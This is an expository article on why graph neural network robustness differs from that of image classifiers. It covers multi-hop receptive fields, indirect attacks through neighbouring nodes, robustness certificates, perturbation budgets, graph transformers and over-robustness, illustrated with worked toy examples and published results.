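# Why robustness differs between graph neural networks and image classifiers: the dependence of a node's prediction on its multi-hop neighbourhood

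## What does a graph neural network read when it classifies one node?

A graph neural network takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, with edges that link some of them in pairs. Each node usually has attributes, a list of numbers that describes it. A social platform can be represented as a graph, with users as nodes and their interactions as edges, and so can a power grid. In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) surveys twelve fields that use these networks, including drug discovery and fraud detection, and considers them the default for data that consist of things and the relations between them.

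In node classification, a common task for graph neural networks, the network receives one large graph and the classes of a few of its nodes, and it predicts the classes of the others. The usual example is a citation network. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses several, including Cora, which has 2,708 papers as nodes, 5,429 citations as edges, and 1,433 attributes for each paper that record which words occur in it. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes, and the network trains on the labels of 20 papers per class, 140 in all.

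A classifier is robust when small changes to its input leave its prediction unchanged. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) recount in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* that researchers first developed methods for checking robustness on image classifiers and later adapted them to graphs. An ordinary image classifier predicts a class from one picture, so editing another picture does not affect the result. A graph neural network's prediction for a paper in Cora, however, can change when someone edits the word list of a different paper two citations away.

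The contrast often drawn between independent images and dependent nodes applies to whole-image classification, but not to every vision or graph task. Image segmentation, for example, labels every pixel of one shared picture. Some graph neural networks predict a single class for a whole graph, such as a protein. For these, *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) defines robustness much as one would for an image, requiring the predicted class to stay the same even if every node attribute changes by up to a small amount. The problem arises when a model must make a separate prediction for each node in a single graph.

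### One round of message passing

Nearly all the networks in question work by message passing. The general scheme comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who wanted to predict properties of molecules and noticed that at least eight existing models were variants of one procedure. Each node v holds a vector h_v, which starts out as its attributes. In each round, every node computes

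m_v = sum of M(h_v, h_w, e_vw) over all neighbours w of v

h_v′ = U(h_v, m_v)

Here e_vw stands for any data attached to the edge, M turns a neighbour's vector into a message, and U combines the sum of the messages with the node's own vector. Training determines M and U, which all nodes share. The order of the neighbours does not matter because their messages are summed. After the last round, the classifier assigns each node the class with the largest entry in that node's vector.

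The graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling, or GCN, is the special case that most of the robustness literature starts from. Stack the vectors of all nodes as the rows of a matrix H. One layer is then

H′ = ReLU(Â H W)

W is a matrix of trained weights, the same for every node, which recombines the numbers inside each vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both act on each node's vector separately, so only Â moves information between nodes. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Â is A with 1s added on the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour, and with the entry for v and w then divided by √(d_v · d_w), where d_v is the number of links at v, including its link to itself. Row v of Â H is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors at v and at its neighbours. The division keeps nodes with very many links from dominating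 the sums at their neighbours.

The standard model has two such layers, with a softmax in place of the last ReLU to turn the final numbers into class probabilities:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁)

X is the matrix of original attributes. If the identity matrix replaces Â, the GCN becomes an ordinary fully connected network that classifies each node by its own attributes alone. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares the two. With two layers, the fully connected network reached 55.9% accuracy and the GCN reached 79.8%. With one layer, they reached 53.1% and 70.8%.

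That gap is the reason for using the neighbourhood at all. The simplest defence is to ignore the edges, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that such a structure-blind baseline is already robust to any change in them. In the two-layer comparison above, however, this defence would lower accuracy by 24 percentage points. The loss must vary from graph to graph. Kipf and Welling expected their method to do best where the edges hold information that the attributes lack.

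### How far the reading reaches

The k-hop neighbourhood of a node v is the set of all nodes within k links of v, including v itself. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) use the term this way in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) instead uses it only for the nodes exactly k links from v.

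We call this set N_k(v). If the edges are fixed, we can prove by induction that the vector at v after k rounds depends only on the attributes of the nodes in N_k(v).

When k = 0, no round has run, so the vector at v is v's list of attributes. Since N_0(v) contains only v, the claim holds.

Now suppose the claim holds after k rounds for every node in the graph. Round k + 1 computes the new vector at v from the old vectors at v and its neighbours. The old vector at a neighbour u depends only on N_k(u). Any node within k links of u is within k + 1 links of v, because u is one link away from v. So the new vector at v depends only on N_{k+1}(v), and the claim holds after k + 1 rounds.

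This is an upper limit. Some nodes inside the neighbourhood may not affect the prediction, because a ReLU may set the relevant number to zero or the trained weights may cancel it. The limit is still useful to a defender because it guarantees that nodes outside the neighbourhood have no effect. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) expresses this guarantee in terms of paths: if no path of at most k edges leads from a node to the target, an attacker who controls that node's attributes cannot change the target's prediction by altering them.

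The nodes and edges that can affect one prediction make up its receptive field. Papers differ in how they count layers. Zügner and Günnemann count the input as layer one, so their network with L layers performs L − 1 rounds and covers L − 1 hops, while most others count k layers for k hops. Large receptive fields take a lot of computation. *Neighbor-Sampling Based Momentum Stochastic Methods for Training Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual remedy for big, dense graphs, which is to use only a sample of the neighbours in each round of training.

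### A graph of six nodes

A graph small enough to work out by hand makes all this concrete. It is a path:

c – a – t – b – d – e

Each node has a single number as its attribute, −1 for e and +1 for every other node. In each round, every node replaces its value with the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. After two rounds, the sign of a node's value gives its class. This example follows node t.

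| | c | a | t | b | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| After one round | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/9 | 4/9 | 1/6 |

To see where the score of t comes from, leave the starting values as letters. After one round the value at a is (c + a + t)/3, the value at t is (a + t + b)/3 and the value at b is (t + b + d)/3. The second round averages these three, which gives

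score of t = (c + 2a + 3t + 2b + d)/9

With the values above, that is 9/9 = 1. A node's weight grows with the number of ways to get from it to t in two steps, where staying put counts as a step. There are three ways from t itself, two each from a and b, and one each from c and d. There are none from e, so e has no weight and its value does not affect the score of t. One more round would give e a weight of 1/27 and lower the score of t to 25/27.

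In the last column, e's own value is −1, but its final value is 1/6, which puts it in the positive class. A structure-blind baseline would have put it in the negative class. The neighbours may have corrected a noisy value or overridden a true one. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so which one happened depends on what the numbers represent.

The toy graph leaves out the trained weights and the ReLU, so its score is a plain weighted sum. It also uses a plain mean instead of the GCN's scaling. Under the GCN's scaling, an edge that leads out of the two-hop neighbourhood can affect the score of t, even though the attribute at its far end cannot. For example, deleting the edge between d and e does not change the score of t under the plain mean. Under the GCN's scaling, the link between b and d starts with weight 1/√(3 · 3), because each node has three links, counting its link to itself.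 Deleting the edge to e leaves d with two links, which raises the weight to 1/√(3 · 2) and the share of d in the score of t from 0.11 to about 0.14.

A careful definition of the receptive field therefore has to list edges as well as nodes. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) mark the nodes whose attributes can influence a given prediction and, separately, the entries of the adjacency matrix that can. The prediction stays the same as long as every marked item does. They mark everything that could influence the prediction under any change the attacker is allowed to make, because an attacker who can add edges can bring distant nodes into the receptive field.

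### Attacks and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to alter a prediction. The target node is the node whose prediction the change is meant to alter. On a graph, an attribute perturbation changes the numbers stored at nodes but leaves the edges unchanged, while a structure perturbation adds or removes edges.

It also matters whether the attack comes before or after training. In a test-time attack (many papers write "evasion"), the network's weights are already fixed, and the attacker changes the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before training. On Cora, adding a few false citations to the graph after training is a test-time attack, and mislabelling a few of the 140 training papers is poisoning. The induction above protects only against test-time attacks. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in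 *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, specify that nodes beyond the receptive field have no effect "when the model is given". Training fits one set of weights to all the labelled nodes, and the network uses those weights at every node, so a false label at the far end of the graph can affect the prediction for t through W even if no path of edges connects them.

A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes a given prediction. Researchers want proofs because defences tested only against known attacks have a poor record against new ones. For the six-node graph, we can work out a certificate by hand. If the attacker may flip the sign of any one value, a flip from +1 to −1 lowers the score of t by twice the weight of the flipped node. The largest weight is 3/9, at t itself, so the score cannot fall below 1 − 6/9 = 1/3. Since the score stays positive,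 no single flip anywhere in the graph can change the prediction for t.

Real networks do not allow such a quick check. Lu and colleagues show that for edge changes the exact question is NP-complete even when the network is fixed, so no known algorithm answers it efficiently in all cases. Many methods instead compute a cautious bound on the worst case. If the prediction stays the same even under this bound, the certificate is valid. Otherwise, the node may be open to attack or the bound may be too loose, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

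Now the two certification problems can stand side by side. For an image classifier f and a picture x, in the form that Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, give for the standard case, one has to prove:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The allowed inputs form a ball of radius ε around one picture. For a graph neural network, a graph G and a target node t, one has to prove:

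f_t(G′) = f_t(G) for every G′ in B(G)

Here f_t is the class the network assigns to t, and B(G) is the set of graphs the attacker can produce from G. Both statements describe a worst case, and one can rewrite them in terms of a margin. Zügner and Günnemann, who allow only attributes to change, define the margin as the score of the current class minus the score of a rival class, and look for its smallest value under any allowed change. If that minimum is positive for every rival, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

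The two problems have the same form, and a whole graph could be treated as a single input, but they differ in where the changes may fall. Every x′ in the ball is an altered version of the input being classified. In B(G), the target node may be unchanged, with all the changes elsewhere in its receptive field, so, as Zügner and Günnemann write, "we cannot restrict perturbations to the instance itself". A Cora paper has 1,433 attributes. If nineteen other papers lie within two links of it, a two-layer GCN takes 20 × 1,433 = 28,660 attributes as input when it classifies that paper, and a certificate against attribute changes has to cover all of them.

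The ε-ball used for images does not suit a graph like Cora either. Work on images often sets ε below 0.1, but an attribute that is either 0 or 1 cannot change by so little, so the limit has to be on the number of changes. For node t in the six-node graph, the worst case is taken over the attribute values of c, a, t, b and d, so it depends on four nodes besides t.

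## Can a prediction be changed without touching the node itself?

An attacker can change the prediction for t on the six-node graph without altering t itself. The score of t is (c + 2a + 3t + 2b + d)/9, which starts at 1. Flipping a, b and c from +1 to −1 lowers it to (−1 − 2 + 3 − 2 + 1)/9 = −1/9, so t changes class although its own value is still +1. Two flips outside t are not enough, because even flipping a and b only lowers the score to 1/9. An attacker who may also alter t needs just two flips, for instance t and a, instead of three.

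In a real network, this extra vulnerability depends on how many other nodes can affect the prediction and how much each can change it. Another round of message passing brings in more nodes but usually reduces each one's influence.

### How many nodes are within reach

Dataset tables usually list the numbers of nodes and edges, which give the average number of links per node, d. The tables do not list the size of a two-hop neighbourhood, but d gives a rough estimate. If every node has exactly d links and no two paths from a given node lead to the same node, then 1 + d² nodes lie within two links of it, including the node itself, and another d(d − 1)² lie exactly three links away.

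The table below applies this to five common test graphs. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) gives the counts for the citation networks Citeseer and Cora-ML and for Polblogs, a network of political blogs. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the figures for Cora and Reddit. In the Reddit graph, the nodes are posts, and two posts share an edge if the same user commented on both.

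| Graph | Nodes | Average links per node | Estimate within two links | Estimate within three links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3.6 | 14 | 37 |
| Cora | 2,708 | 4.0 | 17 | 53 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 5.7 | 33 | 158 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 27.4 | 749 | more than the graph holds |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 492 | more than the graph holds | more than the graph holds |

These numbers are estimates. Shared neighbours make the true numbers smaller, and hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make them larger. Where an estimate exceeds the number of nodes in the graph, many paths must overlap, so it shows only that a few hops can reach a large part of the graph. Still, the difference between the sparse citation networks and the dense graphs is too large to be an artefact of the method.

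Reach also varies within one graph. Xu and colleagues followed random walks through a social network from Google Plus. Walks that began in the densely linked core could reach almost the entire graph within a few steps, while walks that began in a sparse, tree-like part stayed among a small fraction of the nodes until they reached the core after five steps and spread quickly. Two users of the same social network can therefore have very different numbers of potential attackers, even when the graph neural network uses the same number of layers for both.

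### How much each of them counts

Xu and colleagues measure the influence of node y on node x by how strongly the final vector at x responds to a tiny change in the attributes of y. They take the derivative of each entry of that vector with respect to each attribute of y and add up the absolute values. Dividing this sum by the total over all nodes gives shares that add up to 1, which they call the influence distribution of x.

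For a GCN that takes plain averages, they prove that this distribution is, in expectation, the distribution of where a k-step random walk from x ends, with one step for each layer. Each step goes to one of the current node's neighbours or stays at the current node, and all of these options are equally likely. On the six-node graph, the end-point probabilities for a two-step walk from t are the weights in the score of t.

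The proof starts from the chain rule, which turns the derivative into a sum over all k-step paths between x and y. Each path contributes a product with three parts:

- a factor of 1/d for each node the walker leaves, where d counts the node's link to itself;
- the trained weights, which are the same for every path because all nodes share them;
- a 1 or a 0 for each ReLU along the way, depending on whether it lets the change through.

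The theorem assumes that every path is open with the same probability. The trained weights and the ReLU factor then scale every node's influence equally and cancel when the shares are normalized to sum to 1. Only the products of 1/d remain, and their sum over all paths from x to y is the probability that the walker ends at y.

Whether a real ReLU activates depends on the input, which an attacker can change, but the proof assumes that it activates at random. The proof also averages the derivatives before taking their size, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are simplifications, but the influence distributions they plotted for trained GCNs looked much like the random-walk distributions.

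The standard GCN scaling gives nearly the same result, but with 1/√(d_x · d_y) in place of 1/d_x at the ends of each path, so the number of links at y also matters. A neighbour with 4 links, counting its link to itself, has five times the weight of a neighbour with 100. *Structack* (2021), a study of attacks on graph structure, points out that the scaling which keeps hubs from dominating can make a network more vulnerable to nodes with few links.

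Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, replace the average with an upper limit. Let s be a node exactly k links from i, and let the network have k layers. Treating each node's vector as a single number for simplicity, they prove that

|∂h_i/∂x_s| ≤ (αβ)^k · (Â^k)_is

Here h_i is the final value at i, x_s is the attribute at s, and α and β are upper limits on the slopes of the update function U and the message function M. The entry (Â^k)_is is the sum of the weights of all k-step paths between the two nodes. In a tree where every node has three links, each step has weight 1/4 and only one path joins i to s, so the entry is 1/4^k. Topping and colleagues find the same kind of exponential decay in a binary tree.

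The decay of influence with distance has been studied as a defect because it prevents a network from learning tasks that depend on distant nodes, but it is useful to a defender. *GNNBleed* (2023), a study of how outsiders can infer private edges from a network's outputs, found that the effect of a perturbation shrank with distance in a trained GCN with the LastFM dataset.

A single node's influence decays with distance, but the number of nodes grows. In the three-link tree with two layers and no ReLU, the target has 4/16 of the total weight, its three neighbours have 2/16 each, and the six nodes two links away have 1/16 each. Together those six have 6/16, more than the target itself. In a tree with 27 links per node, about the average in Polblogs, a single node two links away has a share of only 0.13%, but the 702 nodes at that distance have 90% in total.

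### Why a small influence is not a guarantee

A derivative describes the response to a tiny change, but attackers can make large ones. Suppose a network passes a neighbour's value x through ReLU(−x). At x = 1 the output is 0 and stays 0 for any small change in x, so its derivative with respect to x is zero. Flipping x to −1 raises the output to 1. Zügner and colleagues found the same problem with edges. The derivative for an edge often disagreed with the actual effect of adding or removing it, and in some of their examples it had the wrong sign.

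Even where the response is linear, a large change to a node with a small weight can have a large effect. Node c has only 1/9 of the weight in the score of t, but if it could take any value, setting it to −9 would by itself bring the score to −1/9. The attacker can also combine many small effects, as in the opening example. A small change is enough to flip the prediction for a target whose score is already close to the boundary, and an average over many nodes does not reveal such targets.

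Topping and colleagues' limit differs because α and β can cover every input the attacker might choose. If they do, and the edges are fixed, multiplying the limit by the largest allowed change at s gives a worst-case bound for that one node. However, the bound raises the product of the network's steepest slopes to the power k. In the three-link tree, αβ = 4 is enough to cancel the whole decay, so the bound no longer improves with distance.

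### Attacks through other nodes

Early experiments on such attacks mostly used small citation networks and two-layer GCNs. Zügner and colleagues introduced the best-known attack, Nettack, in 2018. Its direct form alters the target's own attributes and edges, while what they call an influencer attack alters those of five nodes chosen at random from the target's neighbourhood. They limited the number of changes to the target's number of links plus two, and required the changes to preserve certain statistics of the graph so that the attack would be hard to notice.

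For each of five random splits of the data, they attacked 40 nodes that the model had classified correctly, some by a wide margin and some narrowly. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly. The last column gives the results for a crude baseline, which links the target to random nodes of other classes.

| Graph | No attack | Direct attack | Influencer attack | Random edges at the target |
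|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90% | 1% | 67% | 61% |
| Citeseer | 88% | 2% | 62% | 60% |
| Polblogs | 93% | 6% | 86% | 36% |

Indirect attacks work, but they are much less effective than direct ones. On all three graphs, random edges at the target did more damage than carefully chosen changes at its neighbours. This influencer attack was weakest on Polblogs, possibly because five nodes are a small part of a neighbourhood there. It also required the attacker to know about 75% of the graph, while a direct attack remained effective with only 10%.

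Zügner and colleagues obtained these figures after retraining the networks on the altered graph, so some of the effect on the target may have come from changes in the trained weights. When they kept the weights fixed, influencer attacks still succeeded, though less often than direct attacks.

Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, isolates message passing better. Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, the trained network stays fixed, and so do the edges. The attack changes the attributes of one node and tries to force a different node into a chosen class. Takahashi ran it on 200 random combinations of target, class and altered node for each setting, with these success rates:

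| Layers | Distance of the altered node | Cora-ML | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 link | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 links | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 links | 0% | 8% |
| 3 | 3 links | 54% | 87% |
| 4 | 4 links | 17% | 64% |

The 8% on CiteSeer should be 0%, because with fixed edges and two layers, a node three links away cannot affect the target. Takahashi does not explain the result, which is most likely a measurement error. The rest of the table fits the theory well. Each additional layer lets attackers one link further away affect the target, though these attackers succeed less often.

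The high success rates depend on loose limits on the attack, which could change every attribute of the node it altered and use fractions where the real data have only 0s and 1s. When the total size of the change was limited more tightly, distance mattered more. At a limit of 1 on Takahashi's scale, more than 90% of attacks from a direct neighbour succeeded on Cora-ML, compared with about 40% from a random node two links away.

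Takahashi also tested whether the graph's structure alone can predict which nodes are most useful to an attacker. Each node two links from the target received a score based on how many neighbours share the path between them, much like the random-walk probability of Xu and colleagues. Ranking the nodes by this score closely matched ranking them by how small a change was enough to alter the target's prediction, with correlations of 0.92 on Cora-ML and 0.96 on CiteSeer. On Cora-ML, 99% of attacks from the best-placed node succeeded, compared with 90% from the worst-placed node, where the average change was about nine times as large. This score is therefore a good guide to which node an attacker would prefer, but a low score does not prevent an attack from succeeding.

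The dependence of a node's prediction on its neighbourhood helps attackers who cannot inspect the model. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) uses the link between derivatives and random walks to choose which nodes to alter when the attacker can access only part of the graph. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) assumes an attacker who sees neither the model's weights nor its predictions and changes the attributes of a few nodes. It reports a significant loss of performance in three popular types of graph neural network.

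Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who controls a single node and cannot choose which one. They claim that the attacker can force any target into a chosen class by slightly changing the node's attributes or its list of neighbours. For attribute changes, this can only apply to targets whose receptive field contains the attacker's node. An attacker who can change the list of neighbours can avoid this limit by adding a link to the target.

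*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that altering an existing node is unrealistic because it requires a high level of access, and instead studies attackers who add a new node. This objection is stronger for a citation database, where an outsider cannot rewrite published papers, than for a social network, where every user controls at least one account.

Later work extends indirect attacks beyond citation networks. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) applies them to sensor networks in which a graph neural network is used to detect abnormal readings. The attacker may alter data from a limited number of other sensors, but not from the target. The experiments compare several ways of choosing which sensors to alter, using three datasets.

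Whether distance or neighbourhood size matters more depends on what the attacker controls. If the attacker has only one given node several links away, distance helps protect the target, and some certificates grow stronger with distance. Distance also makes an attack more conspicuous. In Takahashi's tests on Cora-ML, an attack from one link away changed the predictions of a median of 4 other nodes, compared with 13.5 for an attack from two links away. But an attacker who can choose among hundreds of nodes will pick the best-placed ones, and one who controls many nodes can combine their small effects on the prediction.

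### Graph transformers

Message passing at least guarantees that nodes outside the k-hop neighbourhood have no effect. Many graph transformers give this up. These networks adapt the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to graphs, and they let every node draw on every other node in a single layer. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, describe the basic mechanism, global attention. For each pair of nodes i and j, the network computes a score w_ij from their current vectors and turns it into a weight:

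α_ij = exp(w_ij) / (sum of exp(w_ik) over all nodes k)

The new vector at i is the sum of the transformed vectors of all nodes j, each multiplied by α_ij. An exponential is never zero, so every node has some weight. If the attention weights for t in the six-node graph were all equal, e would have a weight of 1/6, the same as t itself, whereas two rounds of message passing gave e no weight.

Distance alone no longer protects the target, because the weights depend on the nodes' features. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with equal scores, each node has a weight of 0.1%. If an attacker could raise one node's score by 7, its weight would rise to about 52%, since exp(7) is roughly 1,097. How far an attacker can raise a score depends on the trained weights and the allowed changes, but the formula does not limit a remote node to a small weight.

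Attention by itself ignores edges, so most graph transformers add information about each node's position, such as its shortest distance to every other node or random-walk probabilities. One new edge can therefore also have wider effects, because it can shorten many of these distances at once.

Foth and colleagues attacked five graph transformers by changing edges or adding nodes at test time. One task, CLUSTER, uses artificial graphs with six groups of nodes. Only one node in each group is labelled, and the network must assign all the others to their groups. When few edges were changed, the transformers were consistently more robust on this task than the message-passing networks, though they were also more accurate before the attack. Most of the damaging changes involved the few labelled nodes, which are important for any model on this task.

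The robustness ranking changed when models had to use the graph of users who shared a news story to decide whether the story was fake. The attacker could add users to that graph, and changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. A plain GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, although one transformer, SAN, held up surprisingly well.

So global reach did not lead to the same result everywhere. The experiments also cannot isolate the effect of global reach, because the attacks changed the position information along with the graph's structure and did not test distant nodes' attributes separately. The transformers became substantially more robust when Foth and colleagues included attacked graphs in the training. Foth and colleagues conclude that these flexible models can gain more from such training than message-passing networks do.

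## Which changes to the neighbourhood should leave a prediction unchanged?

The attacks described so far worked under very different limits. Nettack could make only a few changes to the graph, while Takahashi's attack could rewrite every attribute of a node. A proof that a prediction is stable must cover a set of changed graphs, B(G), chosen in advance.

A limit on changes to a graph has to count them when attributes are 0 or 1 and edges are either present or absent, because the small ball of perturbations used for images does not fit such values. With images, a person can also compare the original and the changed version and confirm that they show the same thing. Nobody can inspect thousands of nodes in a citation graph and judge whether a paper still belongs to its original class, and no substitute for this visual check is as simple as counting changes.

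### Global and local budgets

Zügner and Günnemann limit attribute changes with two numbers. The global budget Q is the largest number of attributes the attacker may flip in total, and the local budget q is the largest number at any one node. Let X be the original matrix of attributes, with one row per node, and X′ the attacker's version. The attacker may choose any X′ made of 0s and 1s for which

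sum of |X′_nj − X_nj| over all nodes n and attributes j ≤ Q

sum of |X′_nj − X_nj| over all attributes j ≤ q, for every node n

Each term is 0 or 1, so the sums count flips. For a single target, only the nodes in its receptive field matter.

Zügner and Günnemann set the local budget q to 1% of the number of attributes and ran many of their tests with a total budget Q of 12 flips. On Cora-ML, which has 2,879 attributes per paper, q is about 28, so an attacker can make all twelve flips at one node and the local budget has no effect. On PubMed, a citation network with 500 attributes per paper, q is 5, so the attacker has to spread the twelve flips over at least three nodes.

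Changes to edges also need a budget. In their 2026 work on poisoning, Gosch and colleagues count the edges that are in one graph but not the other, so adding or deleting an edge counts as 1 and moving one end of an edge counts as 2. Many papers set the global budget to a percentage of all edges. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) calculate that 5% of Cora's 5,278 edges is 263 changes. The average paper in Cora has about four links, but without a local budget the attacker could make all 263 changes at a single paper.

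Schuchardt and colleagues set separate global budgets for adding attributes, deleting attributes, adding edges and deleting edges, with optional local budgets that can differ from node to node. A defender can then describe an attacker who can add citations but not remove them. They also limit the attacker to controlling at most σ nodes. Attributes can change only at those nodes, and every changed edge must have at least one end among them. One end is enough because a user of a social network can often link to another account without controlling it.

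The attacker chooses S, so a proof for σ = 3 has to hold for every choice of three nodes. On the six-node graph, with one flip allowed per node, an attacker with Q = 2 can change the prediction for t by flipping t and a. If σ = 1, the attacker cannot make the second flip, and the score of t stays at least 1/3, however large Q is.

### How many changed graphs a budget allows

The number of ways to flip exactly Q of a node's D attributes is the binomial coefficient C(D, Q). If the attacker can spread the flips over m nodes, the number rises to C(mD, Q). When Q is small compared with D, this is about m^Q times as many, because there are m times as many attributes to choose from for each flip. For 30 nodes and Q = 12, the factor is 30^12, or about 5 × 10^17. With Cora-ML's 2,879 attributes, the number of possible changes rises from about 7 × 10^32 to about 4 × 10^50.

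An attacker who changes edges chooses which pairs of nodes to connect or disconnect. Zügner and Günnemann's copy of Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes, which form about 4.5 million pairs (2,995 × 2,994 / 2). Only 8,416 of these pairs are connected, so more than 99% of the possible changes would add an edge. There are about 10^60 ways to choose ten changes. If the attacker may only change edges at the target node, 2,994 pairs remain, and there are still about 4.5 billion ways to choose three of them.

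These counts rule out checking every changed graph, but a large count does not by itself make a proof hard. Images can be certified even though the ε-ball around an image contains infinitely many others. On the six-node graph, the score is a weighted sum, so the worst set of flips of any size is easy to find by sorting the nodes by weight. In a real network, the effect of one flip depends on the others, because together they determine which ReLUs are active. The methods in the next sections therefore bound the score over all the allowed graphs at once.

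### When new neighbours are new evidence

A graph neural network uses a node's neighbourhood because the neighbours provide evidence about the node's class. If enough of them change, the best prediction may change too. Leaving the prediction unchanged would then be a mistake, even though a robustness test would count it as a success.

For each node in Cora-ML, Zügner and Günnemann measured the share of its two-hop neighbourhood that the classifier puts in the node's own class. Almost all the nodes that provably withstand 50 or more attribute changes have a share of at least 80%. Nodes with a medium number of neighbours appear to be the most robust. They suggest that each neighbour has more influence when a node has few of them, and that a node with many neighbours gives an attacker more places to make changes.

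A small budget of edge changes does not guarantee that the evidence for a node's class survives, because most nodes have few links. Four deletions can cut an average Cora paper off from all its neighbours. Preserving graph statistics, as Nettack does, does not guarantee it either, as Gosch and colleagues show with a simple argument. If nodes i and j are in class A and nodes u and v are in class B, replacing the edges (i, j) and (u, v) with (i, v) and (u, j) leaves every node with as many links as before, but turns two links within classes into two links across classes. Repeating this swap can turn a graph whose nodes mostly link to their own class into one whose nodes mostly link to other classes, without changing the distribution of links per node.

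Measuring how often the right answer changes requires knowing the right answer for the changed graph. Gosch and colleagues therefore generate artificial graphs from a known probability model, the contextual stochastic block model. Each node is assigned one of two classes with equal probability. Its 21 attributes are drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the class, and the two means are K standard deviations apart. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, each node has on average about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 outside it, much as in Cora.

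Because the recipe is known, one can calculate the probability of each class for a newly added node from its attributes, its links and the classes of all other nodes. The Bayes classifier picks the likelier class, and no other classifier has a lower expected error. If the two classes are equally large, its decision depends on the sign of

log-odds of class A = attribute term + 1.44 × (links to A − links to B)

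The 1.44 follows from the two link probabilities. Each link multiplies the odds by about 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, and missing links add slightly to the effect. Gosch and colleagues prove that adding a link to the other class and deleting a link to the node's own class shift the decision by the same amount, and that these are the most efficient ways to change it.

Suppose a node of class A has three links to A, one link to B and uninformative attributes. Its log-odds are 2 × 1.44 = 2.88, or about 18 to 1 in favour of A. Two new links to B make the odds even, and a third makes B more likely, at about 4 to 1. If the attributes are informative, it takes more new links to make B more likely, because the attributes add an average of K²/2 to the log-odds of the true class. That equals the effect of about a third of a link at K = 1 and nearly nine links at K = 5.

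Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs for each value of K and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time. They then linked each test node to nodes of the other class and checked whether the Bayes classifier's answer changed. The three right-hand columns give the share of test nodes for which it changed.

| K | Best accuracy from attributes alone | Best accuracy with edges | Changed by 1 edge | Changed by 3 edges | Changed by 2 more edges than the node has |
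|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The last column uses the same budget as Nettack. At K = 1 and below, where the attributes are weak evidence, this budget lets an attacker change the right answer for almost every node, because the new links outnumber the old ones. A single edge is enough for about one node in eleven at K = 1. At K = 3, where edges still raise the best accuracy by about five points, the full budget is enough for about half the nodes. Some of the predictions that Nettack changed on real citation networks may therefore have been reasonable responses to a changed graph.

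### Over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues use the Bayes classifier, g, as a reference for judging another classifier, f. Both definitions below start from a graph G on which f and g assign the same class to the target node t.

- A changed graph G′ is adversarial if g gives t the same class as before and f does not.
- A changed graph G′ is an over-robust example if g gives t a different class and f does not.

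A classifier that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples, because no change to the graph can alter its prediction. It can still have many over-robust examples, so the second definition identifies a fault that the usual robustness tests miss.

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a node's prediction withstands, divide by the node's number of links and average over the test nodes. They then repeat the calculation, but stop each count when the right answer changes. Over-robustness is the fraction by which the second average is lower than the first. If a prediction stays the same through four changes but the right answer switches at the third, the prediction should have stayed the same for only the first two, so over-robustness is 50%.

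In their main test, they link each target node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar attributes, adding at most as many links as the target already had. All six types of graph neural network were over-robust when edges mattered for the classification. For a GCN at K = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness.

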